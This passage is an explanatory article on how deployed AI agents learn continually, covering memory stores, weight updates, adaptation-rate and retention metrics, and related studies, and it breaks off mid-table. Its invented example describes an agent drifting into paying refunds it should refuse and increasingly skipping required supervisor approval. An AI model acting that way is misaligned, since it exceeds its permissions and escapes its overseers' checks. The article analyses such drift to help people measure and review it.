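# How fast a deployed AI agent adapts, what it retains, and who decides what may change

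## The ways a deployed agent can change

A deployed AI agent is an AI system in real use that writes text and takes actions with tools, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. It consists of a model, its operator's instructions, any memory it keeps, and the permissions that limit what its tools can access or change. Many agents continue to change after release because they keep notes, users correct them, or someone retrains the model on what happened in use. Researchers use the term continual learning for learning from a stream of experience while trying to keep what was learned before. The two most important measurements of it are adaptation rate and retention, though neither determines who should permit the changes. Adaptation rate is how much the agent improves on new material for a given amount of experience, time or computing. Retention is how much of its earlier ability and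 behaviour remains afterwards.

Suppose a company that sells household goods puts a support agent on its website. The agent answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. Every evening, a supervisor reads the day's conversations and corrects the agent's mistakes, such as telling a customer that the shop takes back opened paint or promising delivery to an island the courier no longer serves. What happens to these corrections depends on where the company puts them.

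The model inside the agent is a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and engineers can later fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as corrected conversations. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has looked up. A memory store is a folder of files or a database outside the model, and software copies notes from it into the context window when they seem relevant. So the supervisor's correction about paint could go into a live conversation, the memory store, or the weights.

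### Four levels

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what changes in them, as groundwork for a proposal to test how a system's behaviour changes over time. The levels below come from the paper, but the remedies in the last column do not; they follow from where each change occurs.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
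|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Learning within a session | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | The user in that session | Start a new session |
| Learning through a store | Notes or files outside the model | Across sessions, until someone edits them | One user, or everyone whose sessions read the same store | Correct or delete the note |
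| Learning that alters parameters | The weights, or the way the agent's components connect | Across sessions, until further training | One customer with a separate copy, or every user of a shared model | Restore a saved earlier copy |

Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$. The system answers an input $x$ by sampling from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. After each turn, an update rule computes the next state from the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t}$ always equals $z_{0,0}$, so the same question has the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when.

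That standard is so strict that even a chatbot that can refer back to your previous message fails it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic account of the field, describes the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen. This is a narrower claim, because the system around the weights can still learn a good deal.

Learning within a session is the shortest-lived kind. A customer tells the support agent that she has moved house, and the agent uses the new address until the chat closes. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Mistakes the agent picks up during a session are lost when it ends, which is useful, but so are a supervisor's corrections, and the next customer with an opened tin of paint gets the same wrong answer.

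A memory store lets an agent keep what it learns from one session to the next. This is roughly what the developer Anthropic means by "agent memory". According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's research, the term covers knowledge from experience that lasts between sessions. It excludes changes to weights, learning within one conversation, and compaction, where the model summarises old turns to continue in a fresh context window. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) identifies a difficulty with this kind of memory, which is that the agent has to choose what to record before anyone can tell what will matter. Recording more doesn't solve the problem, and in the experiment behind 机器之心's headline, an agent with 413 notes did worse than one with nine.

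An agent can also repeat errors it has stored. *Claude e il dreaming*, an article in the Italian outlet TecnoAndroid, describes a test on the game Pokémon Red in which Anthropic's model Claude noted a wrong location near Mount Moon, then repeatedly read the note back and took the wrong route. A maintenance process compared the notes with the original record of the session and corrected the entry, after which the agent got as far as Cerulean City. The repair was easy because the note was readable and the log still existed. A company that discards its logs has nothing to check the note against. Correcting a note also doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it, such as paying refunds.

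When an agent learns through changes to its weights, there is usually no entry to correct. Training on the paint conversation slightly changes many numbers that the model also uses for everything else it can do. The dependable remedy is rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier state but also discards anything good it has learned since. A common technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. Engineers can remove the extra set to restore the original model, but they still cannot remove a single lesson from that set.

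### Adaptation, and what looks like it

Adaptation is a change in behaviour that results from the agent's own experience in use and makes it better at something new. Several other kinds of change look much the same to a customer.

In a scheduled release, the developer trains and tests a new version, then chooses when to replace the old one with it. The support agent may be better the next morning, but its conversations need not have caused the improvement. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from their subject for this reason, along with one-off fine-tuning that a user starts.

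Drift is a change in behaviour that nobody specified or requested, and it can come out of the very learning that produced an improvement. If the supervisor keeps marking warm replies as good ones, the agent may get friendlier and also start paying refunds that it should refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. They also cite a real case, though one from a developer's training and not from use: rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model mention goblins more often. (Engineers say "drift" of changes in incoming data too, which is a separate matter.)

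An agent's answers can also become wrong without the agent changing. If a company shortens its returns period and nobody tells the agent, it will keep quoting the old one. Behrouz and colleagues describe this as knowledge going "progressively stale".

Asking the agent a fixed list of old questions again will distinguish most of these cases. Each question should be asked several times, because the answers vary by chance. If the answers match the old ones but are now wrong, the world has changed. If they differ from the old ones, the agent has changed, and the company's records should show whether a release went out, whether anyone asked for the change, and which notes or training runs led to it. The check is weaker when every customer has a separate store, because each customer is then in effect using a different agent.

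Adaptation is difficult to distinguish from release when a developer ships new weights several times a day, each set trained on users' reactions from the last few hours. The coding tool Cursor works at close to this pace. These updates can be called releases, because the developer chooses to ship each one and the weights stay fixed in between. But a user who rejects a suggestion in the morning may see the effect that afternoon, which is hard to describe as anything except learning on the job.

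Whether a change is adaptation, a release or both is better judged by where it came from and whether someone with the power to refuse it reviewed that particular change before it took effect. Frequency can't settle the question, because a developer could run the same training loop once a week instead of continuously. Weight updates learned from use are adaptation, however they are delivered. They are also releases if an engineer reads the test results each time and sometimes rejects an update. If a script trains, tests and ships the updates without anyone reviewing them, the only deliberate decision was to switch the script on. The script is then part of the system, and together with the model it forms a parameter-learning agent whose weights change in steps. If an engineer has only a few minutes to review each update and has never rejected one, the updates are formally releases but may not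 be in practice.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Unlike writing notes, changing an agent's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Training the support agent on new warranty terms also changes weights that it needed for, say, answering in Portuguese. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. Training involves a tradeoff between plasticity, the capacity to learn new material, and stability, the capacity to retain the old. The more freely the weights can change, the faster the model learns and the more it overwrites.

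Every known remedy for forgetting has a drawback. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training, so somebody has to keep those examples, which may be customers' private data. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which leaves less capacity for the new one. A developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. Chen and colleagues say this protects earlier learning best, but the model grows, and what it learns on one task helps less with the next.

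### What is in use in late 2026

Memory features are now common. ChatGPT and Claude keep information about a user between sessions, and tools for businesses go further. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a product announcement from May, lists memory as in public beta and introduces an extension of it, "dreaming", as a research preview. Dreaming runs the maintenance process from the Pokémon test on a schedule. It reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then rewrites the memory store. It can combine lessons from several agents, so a single bad lesson can also reach all of them. The customer chooses whether the rewritten notes take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. Anthropic reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal-software company, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, but the announcement gives no starting rate,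 so the figure is hard to interpret.

Some narrower products do retrain on use. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose customers take an openly available model, connect it to their working applications and collect data on how well it does. The platform then automatically retrains the model on that data. Its clients include Harvey, the financial-analysis company Rogo, and Decagon, which sells customer-support agents much like the invented one. Trajectory's founders say their method differs from unsupervised self-improvement because people stay in control of the training, but they leave open how closely those people examine each new set of weights.

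By contrast, no general-purpose model whose weights learn from use turned up in news reports up to late November 2026, though a developer could run one unannounced. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, describes language models as "largely static" once deployed and announces a method for moving recent knowledge into the weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as research that Google has not put into a product.

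A preprint of 16 November from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities comes closest to a counterexample. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 maths problems it had not seen. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. By the levels above, the model changed its parameters but did not learn continually.

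Developers have reasons besides forgetting to hold back from letting deployed models keep learning. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, warned in an interview IBM published that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," he said. According to Transformer, if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its training eventually.

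### Whether the weights need to learn at all

Some people in the field think this caution sacrifices little because long context windows will be enough. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, but he states their case fairly. Employers often say a new employee takes six months or more to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months, the model could learn the job without changing its weights. Context windows have already grown a great deal. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels, according to Transformer.

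Patel mainly objects that whatever a model learns in context is wasted unless it gets back into the weights. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing goes into serving users, and says this does almost nothing to improve the model, although use reveals a model's real mistakes. He doubts that practice before deployment can fill the gap, because developers can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task but can't rerun an election or a court case that way. He also thinks that an ever-growing context will not scale across users, and that the compression involved in learning helps a learner to generalise. He sees a further hint in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that performance may degrade when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

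Transformer reports that in August 2025 Amodei called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems", which is consistent with a solution in either the context window or the weights. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Given Google's description of deployed models in October, that prediction would be correct only if "satisfying" were read loosely enough to include note-keeping. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a smaller claim, that models without continual learning would still transform the world, which is compatible with Patel's claim.

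Mowshowitz's claim has the best support so far, since agents with fixed weights already do a large share of software engineering. The stronger claims lack a decisive test. The most direct comparison comes from Google's sleep research, as summarised by Search Engine Journal. Models learned to translate into one unfamiliar language after another. Those using ordinary fine-tuning or the context window lost the earlier languages, while the model with a sleep phase lost almost nothing. That favours Patel on skills, but the method's inventors ran the comparison, and a series of translation exercises is very different from six months in a job.

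For the invented support agent, the answer may differ from one correction to the next. The rule about opened paint fits in a sentence, so a store can hold it. A feel for which complaints are really about something else may be impossible to put into notes, and Patel's compression could help there. The drawback, which he does not dwell on, is that nobody can yet read the weights to see what the agent picked up on Tuesday, as a supervisor can with a note.

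## Adaptation rate: how quickly an agent learns

A company can measure how fast its agent learns by testing it before and after each lesson and comparing the scores. This works whether the company keeps its corrections in notes or trains them into the weights. Researchers arrange the scores in a table, and many published measures of learning speed are calculated from it with simple arithmetic.

### The score table

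Let $a(i,j)$ be the agent's success rate on task $j$ after learning stage $i$, where stage 0 is the agent at release. Suppose the invented support agent learns about refunds, then shipping, then a new product. After each stage the company tests it on all three tasks, using questions that played no part in the lessons. These are its scores in percent, also invented:

| | Refunds | Shipping | New product |
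|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After learning refunds | 80 | 36 | 22 |
| After learning shipping | 84 | 78 | 30 |
| After learning the new product | 60 | 72 | 76 |

The refunds score drops from 84 to 60 in the last row, a loss that a retention measure such as backward transfer would register. To measure adaptation, the company looks only at how much each lesson improved its own task:

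$$g_k = a(k,k) - a(k-1,k)$$

This immediate gain is 80 − 40 = 40 points for refunds, 78 − 36 = 42 for shipping and 76 − 30 = 46 for the new product. The shipping gain is measured from 36 rather than 30 because the agent had already gained six points on shipping while learning about refunds.

So the three lessons seem to have gone about equally well. But the agent learned from 200 corrected conversations about refunds, 200 about shipping and only 50 about the new product. If $n_k$ is the number of cases in lesson $k$, the adaptation rate is

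$$r_k = \frac{g_k}{n_k}$$

which comes to 20, 21 and 92 points per 100 cases. The gains are similar, but the agent learned about the new product more than four times as fast.

An agent that starts at 30% can't gain 92 points, so the figure of 92 is not a forecast. Learning usually slows as the score rises, so the rate also depends on when the company stops counting. Suppose the shipping score had reached 76% by the 50th case and rose only slightly over the other 150. The rate over those first 50 cases would be 80 points per 100, and most of the gap between the rates for shipping and the new product would come from the company's decision to keep counting. Chance also affects the scores. If each one rests on 100 test questions, it could be off by up to ten points either way, which makes gains of 40, 42 and 46 impossible to tell apart.

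The table goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who used it for image-recognition networks that learned 20 tasks in a row and saw each example once. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, applied it to three language models small enough to run on a laptop. Each model trained on 500 examples of classifying central-bank statements, then 500 school science questions, then 500 arithmetic problems. The immediate gains, averaged over three runs, were:

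| Model | Central-bank statements | Science questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | +32.7 | +0.6 | −20.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | +28.3 | +14.0 | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +28.0 | +14.4 | −19.7 |

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at it. Qwen's adaptation rate, for example, fell from 5.7 points per 100 examples on the first task to −2.2 on the last. The training answers were bare numbers, so the models may have learned to skip the working that used to get them to the right answer, but the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that training an agent on a task has made it better at that task.

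### Forward transfer

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the agent hasn't learned yet. For $K$ tasks, it is the average head start over the agent at release:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\left[a(k-1,k) - a(0,k)\right]$$

The support agent had a head start of 36 − 30 = 6 points on shipping and 30 − 20 = 10 on the new product, so its forward transfer is (6 + 10)/2 = 8 points.

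Paula and colleagues use this formula. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtracted the score of a network with random weights, which made sense for networks that started untrained. With a language model, that baseline would count everything the model learned before release as transfer. Measured from the release version, Qwen had gained 11.9 points of forward transfer after two tasks, while Llama had lost 6.6, so earlier learning can hinder later learning as well as help it.

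Researchers also use the name "forward transfer" for other quantities. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares a model's score after it has learned a task with the score of a separate model that learned only that task. To measure this, the company would need to train a second agent. Another version, from a US military research programme described below, divides where the formula above subtracts. Under that version, the refunds lesson gives shipping a transfer of 36/30 = 1.2, where 1 means no effect. A reader who sees a forward transfer of 8 in one paper and 1.2 in another therefore can't tell which system did better.

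Forward transfer also makes the immediate gain harder to interpret. If the refunds lesson had already taught the agent most of what it needed for shipping, the agent would have gained little from the shipping lesson and scored a low adaptation rate, even if it was a good learner. It therefore makes sense to report the head start next to the gain.

### Learning curves

A table with one row per lesson shows the agent's scores after each lesson but not how they changed during it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out that testing more often adds rows, up to one for every example, and each column then becomes a learning curve. Let $s(n)$ be the score on one task after $n$ cases.

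The simplest thing to read off the curve is how many cases the agent needs to reach a score $\theta$ that the company considers good enough:

$$N_\theta = \min\{n : s(n) \ge \theta\}$$

If the support agent reached 70% on the new product after 20 cases, then $N_{70}$ is 20, even though the agent took 30 more cases to get from 70% to 76%. The weakness is that the result can depend heavily on the threshold, since an agent that levels off at 69% never reaches 70%.

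The area under the learning curve avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the score over the whole lesson:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(n)$$

Two agents could both go from 30% to 76% accuracy over 50 cases. If one makes the jump after 10 cases and the other after 40, they average 66.8% and 39.2%. Their immediate gains are identical, but the second agent's customers would get mostly wrong answers for 40 cases instead of 10. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) measures the ability to learn a new task by this average, which is the area under the accuracy curve on a scale from 0 to 1. A high starting accuracy also raises the score, so an agent that already knew the material and learned nothing would do very well.

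Sample efficiency compares the agent with a single-task expert, a copy that learns only the task in question. If $S$ is the score at which learning levels off and $N$ is the number of cases needed to get there, then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}}}{S_{\text{expert}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{expert}}}{N_{\text{agent}}}$$

Suppose an expert copy needed 100 cases to level off at 76% on the new product, and the support agent needed 50. The support agent's sample efficiency would be 2, perhaps because knowing about refunds and shipping helped.

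This measure comes from Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2018. Its five teams worked on simulated household robots, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the game StarCraft, and they needed measures that would work for all of them (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023). That paper, *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, credits the threshold and area measures to earlier work by Zhu and colleagues (2020) on transfer between two tasks. In one of its case studies, two versions of a system that recognised household objects had sample efficiencies of 1.61 and 3.40, and the faster version also forgot far more.

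Relative performance, a related measure from the programme, is harder to interpret as a measure of speed. According to *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), a value above one can mean that the agent learned faster than the expert, ended up performing better than it, or both.

All of these measures assume that the right answer stays the same. If the shop shortens its returns period at time $c$, the company wants to know how long the agent takes to get back to its old success rate:

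$$T = \min\{m : s(c+m) \ge s(c^-)\}$$

Here $s(c^-)$ is the score just before the change, and $s(c+m)$ uses the new answers. Recovery time can be hard to measure. Baker and colleagues tried to develop a measure of recovery after a drop in performance but didn't succeed.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes how to test agents that learn through memory, suggests measuring the parts of recovery separately. The company would record how long the agent took to detect the change, how many steps it then needed to recover, how long it kept giving the old answer, and how much the update damaged answers that should have stayed the same. Separate measurements are useful because an agent can detect a change without recovering from it. The proposal cites earlier work in which models could state that a fact had changed but still answered as though it hadn't.

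### The choice of unit

The adaptation rates above count cases, but we can make the same comparison in tokens, working hours or updates to the agent. Suppose a shipping conversation takes about 1,000 tokens and a conversation about the new product takes 10,000, because the agent has to read the manual. The shipping cases arrive over 40 working hours and the rarer product cases over 80. The company updates the agent five times during the shipping lesson and once during the lesson on the new product.

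| Unit | Shipping, 42 points | New product, 46 points | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 cases | 21 | 92 | New product |
| Per 100,000 tokens | 21 | 9.2 | Shipping |
| Per working hour | 1.05 | 0.58 | Shipping |
| Per update | 8.4 | 46 | New product |

The agent is the same in every row. Which unit to use depends on what is scarce. A supervisor who writes every correction by hand should count cases, and whoever pays for computing should count tokens. Hours matter most to customers who get wrong answers while the agent is still learning. Someone who has to approve each change may prefer to count updates, but that unit favours an agent that saves up everything it has learned for one large update, which is the hardest kind to check.

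Published results also show that a method can use fewer tokens but take more time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compares ways of reading from a memory store. Searching for relevant notes put about 226 tokens into the model's context and took 0.154 seconds per question. Summarising the search results first cut that to 44 tokens but took 0.367 seconds. These figures measure the tokens and time needed to use a memory, not to learn.

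### Learning from verdicts and corrections

In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem report the most direct test of something like the support agent. They work for The Memory Company and tested its product, a shared memory store called Spark. The models' weights stayed frozen throughout, so the agents could learn only through the store.

The study used the banking tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. It has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Even leading models have published success rates of only around 25%, which rises to about 40% when they are given the relevant documents directly.

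Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. It went through the whole set once before repeating anything, and its memory store started empty. The experiment had three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next.
- In the experience condition, the agent learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and nothing else. It then wrote itself a note. After a failure, the note could only say what to avoid, since the agent didn't know what would have worked.
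- In the instruction condition, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and wrote it down as a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

The researchers tested Mistral Large, an openly available model, in all three conditions. They skipped the experience condition for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 because of the cost. In a second experiment, each model could read but not add to the notes the other had built up under instruction.

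| Model and condition | Success rate | Gain over no memory, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | |
| Mistral Large, experience | 10.3% | 3.9 (0.8 to 7.2) |
| Mistral Large, instruction | 17.0% | 10.6 (5.7 to 15.7) |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 22.4 (16.0 to 28.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, instruction | 39.7% | 14.9 (8.8 to 21.1) |
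| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 6.6 (1.8 to 11.9) |

Even a verdict alone helped, although the interval for its effect comes close to zero. Corrections helped more, multiplying Mistral's success rate by 2.6 and Sonnet's by 1.6, although Sonnet gained more percentage points.

The success rates average over all four attempts, including the first, when the agent had learned little or nothing. The results for each attempt show speed more clearly. Under instruction, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, then 18, 16 and 23. Its success rate rose 14.4 percentage points after 248 corrections, or about 5.8 points per 100 corrections. Sonnet went from 26 tasks to 48 after 185 corrections, or about 12.3 points per 100. By that measure Sonnet, the stronger model, learned about twice as fast, though each figure comes from a single run.

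Tablan and colleagues also report that instruction let Mistral solve 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. This somewhat overstates the effect, because an agent with no memory would probably solve a few of those 84 tasks by luck if it tried them again. Their task-by-task results show that the instructed agent solved three of the 22 on its first attempt, before it had received any correction on them. It solved 13 of the 22 only once in four attempts.

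A larger limitation is that the agents practised on the same tasks they were tested on. The researchers argue that the notes are more than stored answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and because a different model can use them. That seems right, but a rule that names the exact tool and values to enter is still quite close to an answer, and the experiment didn't measure whether the agents got better at new kinds of task.

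The first-attempt scores suggest that notes from one task helped little with others. By the time an agent reached the last tasks in its first pass, the store already held notes from most of the others. If those notes had been useful for other tasks, first attempts should have gone better with memory than without it. Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt with memory and 6 without, while Sonnet solved 26 and 22. Either difference could be chance, so forward transfer was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. A real shop's questions may overlap more.

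The experiment covers one subject and two models. The paper also reports a hold rate, the share of solved tasks that the agent solves again on the next attempt, but this measures retention rather than learning speed.

### Other tests of learning through memory

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of memory help across many subjects. They turned ten existing tests into streams of tasks. An agent answers one item, finds out whether it was right, updates its memory, and moves on to the next. Unlike the banking agents, it doesn't get the same item again, so its memory helps only if what it learned from earlier items applies to later ones.

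With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, the average score on the question-answering and tool-use tests was 0.54 without memory. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past tasks and puts them in the prompt, raised the average the most, to 0.59. Four of the more elaborate methods did worse than no memory. The simple method raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 0.55 to 0.70, but it left one set of competition maths problems at 0.17 and raised the other only from 0.13 to 0.17.

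These scores average over a whole stream, so like the area under a learning curve, they don't show when the improvement came. That can matter a lot. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* includes an experiment with Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and stores them. At several points in a series of training dialogues, the agent answered the same 50 questions with its accumulated memory and with that memory reset. After 64 dialogues, the memory improved its score by 7.1 points. After 128 it lowered the score by 10.4, and after 256 by 13.9. A company that stopped testing after 64 dialogues would have reported a respectable adaptation rate for an agent that was about to get worse. (A second set of runs brought the early gain down to 3.2 points when pooled with the first, but the later losses remained.)

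### Loss of plasticity

A network whose weights keep changing can also gradually become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because a network could remember everything it had learned and still struggle with the next task. In the score table, forgetting appears as a fall within a column, while loss of plasticity appears as immediate gains that shrink from one lesson to the next, even though the lessons are equally hard.

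In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity with thousands of image-recognition tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier papers had hinted at the effect, and some had found that what a network learned early could harm its later learning. But according to the researchers, none had shown the loss directly in continual learning. The work became better known through a 2024 paper by Dohare and colleagues, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

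Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but also keeps resetting a few selected parts to fresh starting values. The resets give the network new parts to learn with. They reported that this solved the problem in their image tests and in a preliminary test of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

Researchers have not settled on what causes plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) draws on explanations that include dormant neurons, the curvature of the surface that training moves across, and a "spectral collapse" inside the network. These explanations may all describe the same process.

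It isn't clear how much of this applies to a support agent that someone retrains every evening. A large language model has already trained on an enormous range of text, and methods such as LoRA don't change its original weights. But daily training would add up to more than 300 rounds a year, and the support agent's three lessons, with gains of 40, 42 and 46 points, are far too few to reveal a slow decline. A company could check for one by teaching a copy of the agent the same lesson every few months and seeing whether the copy takes longer to learn it. The company would have to discard each copy afterwards so that the lesson stayed new to the agent.

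An agent that learns only through notes can't lose plasticity in this sense, because its weights don't change. The Mem0 results suggest that it can still reach a point where more experience makes it worse.

### When the correction is wrong

Suppose a supervisor misreads a leaflet and tells the support agent that the new product has a five-year warranty, when the warranty is two years. The agent had been giving the right answer, but it notes the correction and from then on tells every customer five years.

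If the company grades the agent's warranty answers against the supervisor's mistaken corrections, the agent's score rises from 0 to 100% after one case. That is an adaptation rate of 10,000 points per 100 cases, and no correct lesson could produce a higher one. If the company grades the answers against the actual warranty, the score falls from 100% to 0 after the same case. A measure of speed therefore needs a separate test of whether the lesson was right, with answers from someone other than the person who gave the correction.

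Tablan and colleagues didn't have to deal with false corrections because, as they acknowledge, their feedback was always accurate. They leave unreliable feedback to other parts of their product, such as ranking notes by how far the system trusts them. But some of their design choices would make a false correction hard to remove. The agent saves each correction under the title "VERIFIED RULE", and its instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a note with that title. If a later conversation seems to conflict with the rule, the agent has to write a separate note. After a failure it can give the rule a poor rating, which makes the rule less likely to come up again, but it can't correct the rule. When feedback is perfect, these protections stop the agent from undoing a correct lesson, but they would equally protect a false one, such as the five-year warranty.

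A company could test for this by giving a copy of the agent a mixture of true and false corrections and measuring how quickly it learns each kind. An agent that learned both equally fast would be showing obedience more than judgement. It is less obvious what the company should want instead. An agent that checked every correction against the shop's documents would reject the false warranty, but it would also reject a true correction from a supervisor who knew about a policy change before anyone had updated the documents. Those corrections are often the most important. In such a case, nobody can tell whether the agent learned the right thing until someone finds out which version is correct, and the agent will be answering customers in the meantime.

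## Retention: what an agent keeps while it learns

The invented support agent's refunds score fell from 84% to 60% while it learned about the new product. The size of the measured loss depends on which earlier score the company uses as the baseline. The company will miss some losses unless it also tests skills that no lesson covered.

The table below repeats the invented scores and adds one such skill. The shop requires a supervisor's approval for large refunds, and the last column shows how often the agent asks for it.

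| | Refunds | Shipping | New product | Asks approval for large refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 40 | 30 | 20 | 99 |
| After learning refunds | 80 | 36 | 22 | 98 |
| After learning shipping | 84 | 78 | 30 | 95 |
| After learning the new product | 60 | 72 | 76 | 88 |

### Backward transfer and forgetting

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared the final score on each task with the score just after that task's own lesson. They left out the last task, because nothing came after it:

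$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[a(K,k) - a(k,k)\right]$$

For the support agent this is ((60 − 80) + (72 − 78))/2 = −13 points. The minus sign means that later lessons lowered the agent's scores on earlier tasks, on average.

Forgetting starts from the best score the agent has ever had on the task:

$$F = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[\max_{i \le K} a(i,k) - a(K,k)\right]$$

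That gives ((84 − 60) + (78 − 72))/2 = 15 points. The difference from backward transfer comes entirely from refunds. The shipping lesson raised the refunds score from 80 to 84 before it fell to 60, a drop of 24 points. Backward transfer is measured from 80, so it includes only 20 points of that drop.

In backward transfer, a gain on one task can also cancel a loss on another. If refunds had ended ten points higher and shipping ten points lower, backward transfer would have been zero, but forgetting would have been five.

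Measuring forgetting as the drop from an agent's best past score can overstate it, because the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. If an agent's true success rate on refunds stays at 80% and a company tests it every evening on 100 new questions, its best score after 30 evenings would typically be about 88%. The agent would then appear to have lost about eight percentage points, although it had forgotten nothing. A company that saves old versions can check for this by retesting the version that scored best on new questions.

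### Retention against the reviewed version

The agent's compliance with the approval rule fell from 99% to 88%, so it now pays 12 in every 100 large refunds without asking, up from one. Neither backward transfer (−13) nor forgetting (15) includes this 11-point loss, because both average over the tasks the agent had lessons on. Backward transfer can't include the rule because the agent never had a lesson on it to measure from. Forgetting could, but only if someone added a column for the rule.

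What the company needs is a comparison with the reviewed version, the last state of the agent that someone tested and approved. If $v$ is that version and $j$ is any skill in the review, whether or not the agent has had a lesson on it, then

$$R_j = a(\text{now}, j) - a(v, j)$$

Here the reviewed version is the agent at release. Retention is +20 points for refunds, +42 for shipping, +56 for the new product and −11 for the approval rule. The average, about +27, hides the loss on the approval rule, so the company should report each skill separately. Performance on refunds is now 20 points above its level at release and 24 below its best.

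The reference version also has to stay fixed. The approval score fell by one point, then three, then seven. If each score comes from 100 test cases, any one of those drops could be due to chance, but the total drop of 11 very probably isn't. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would never see a drop of more than seven. The same would happen if it made every version that passed the new reference without reviewing it carefully.

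Robotics researchers have published a comparison that shows how far these measures can diverge. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, measured retention against the robot's original policy, the program that turns what it sees into movements. They measured forgetting from the stage at which the robot learned each task. Their method leaves the policy frozen, trains a small module to steer it, and rehearses old tasks in a learned simulation. On eight tasks that the simulated robot could already partly do, the results were:

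| Method | Final success rate | Retention, in points | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.7% | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.7% | −52.0 | 53.2 |
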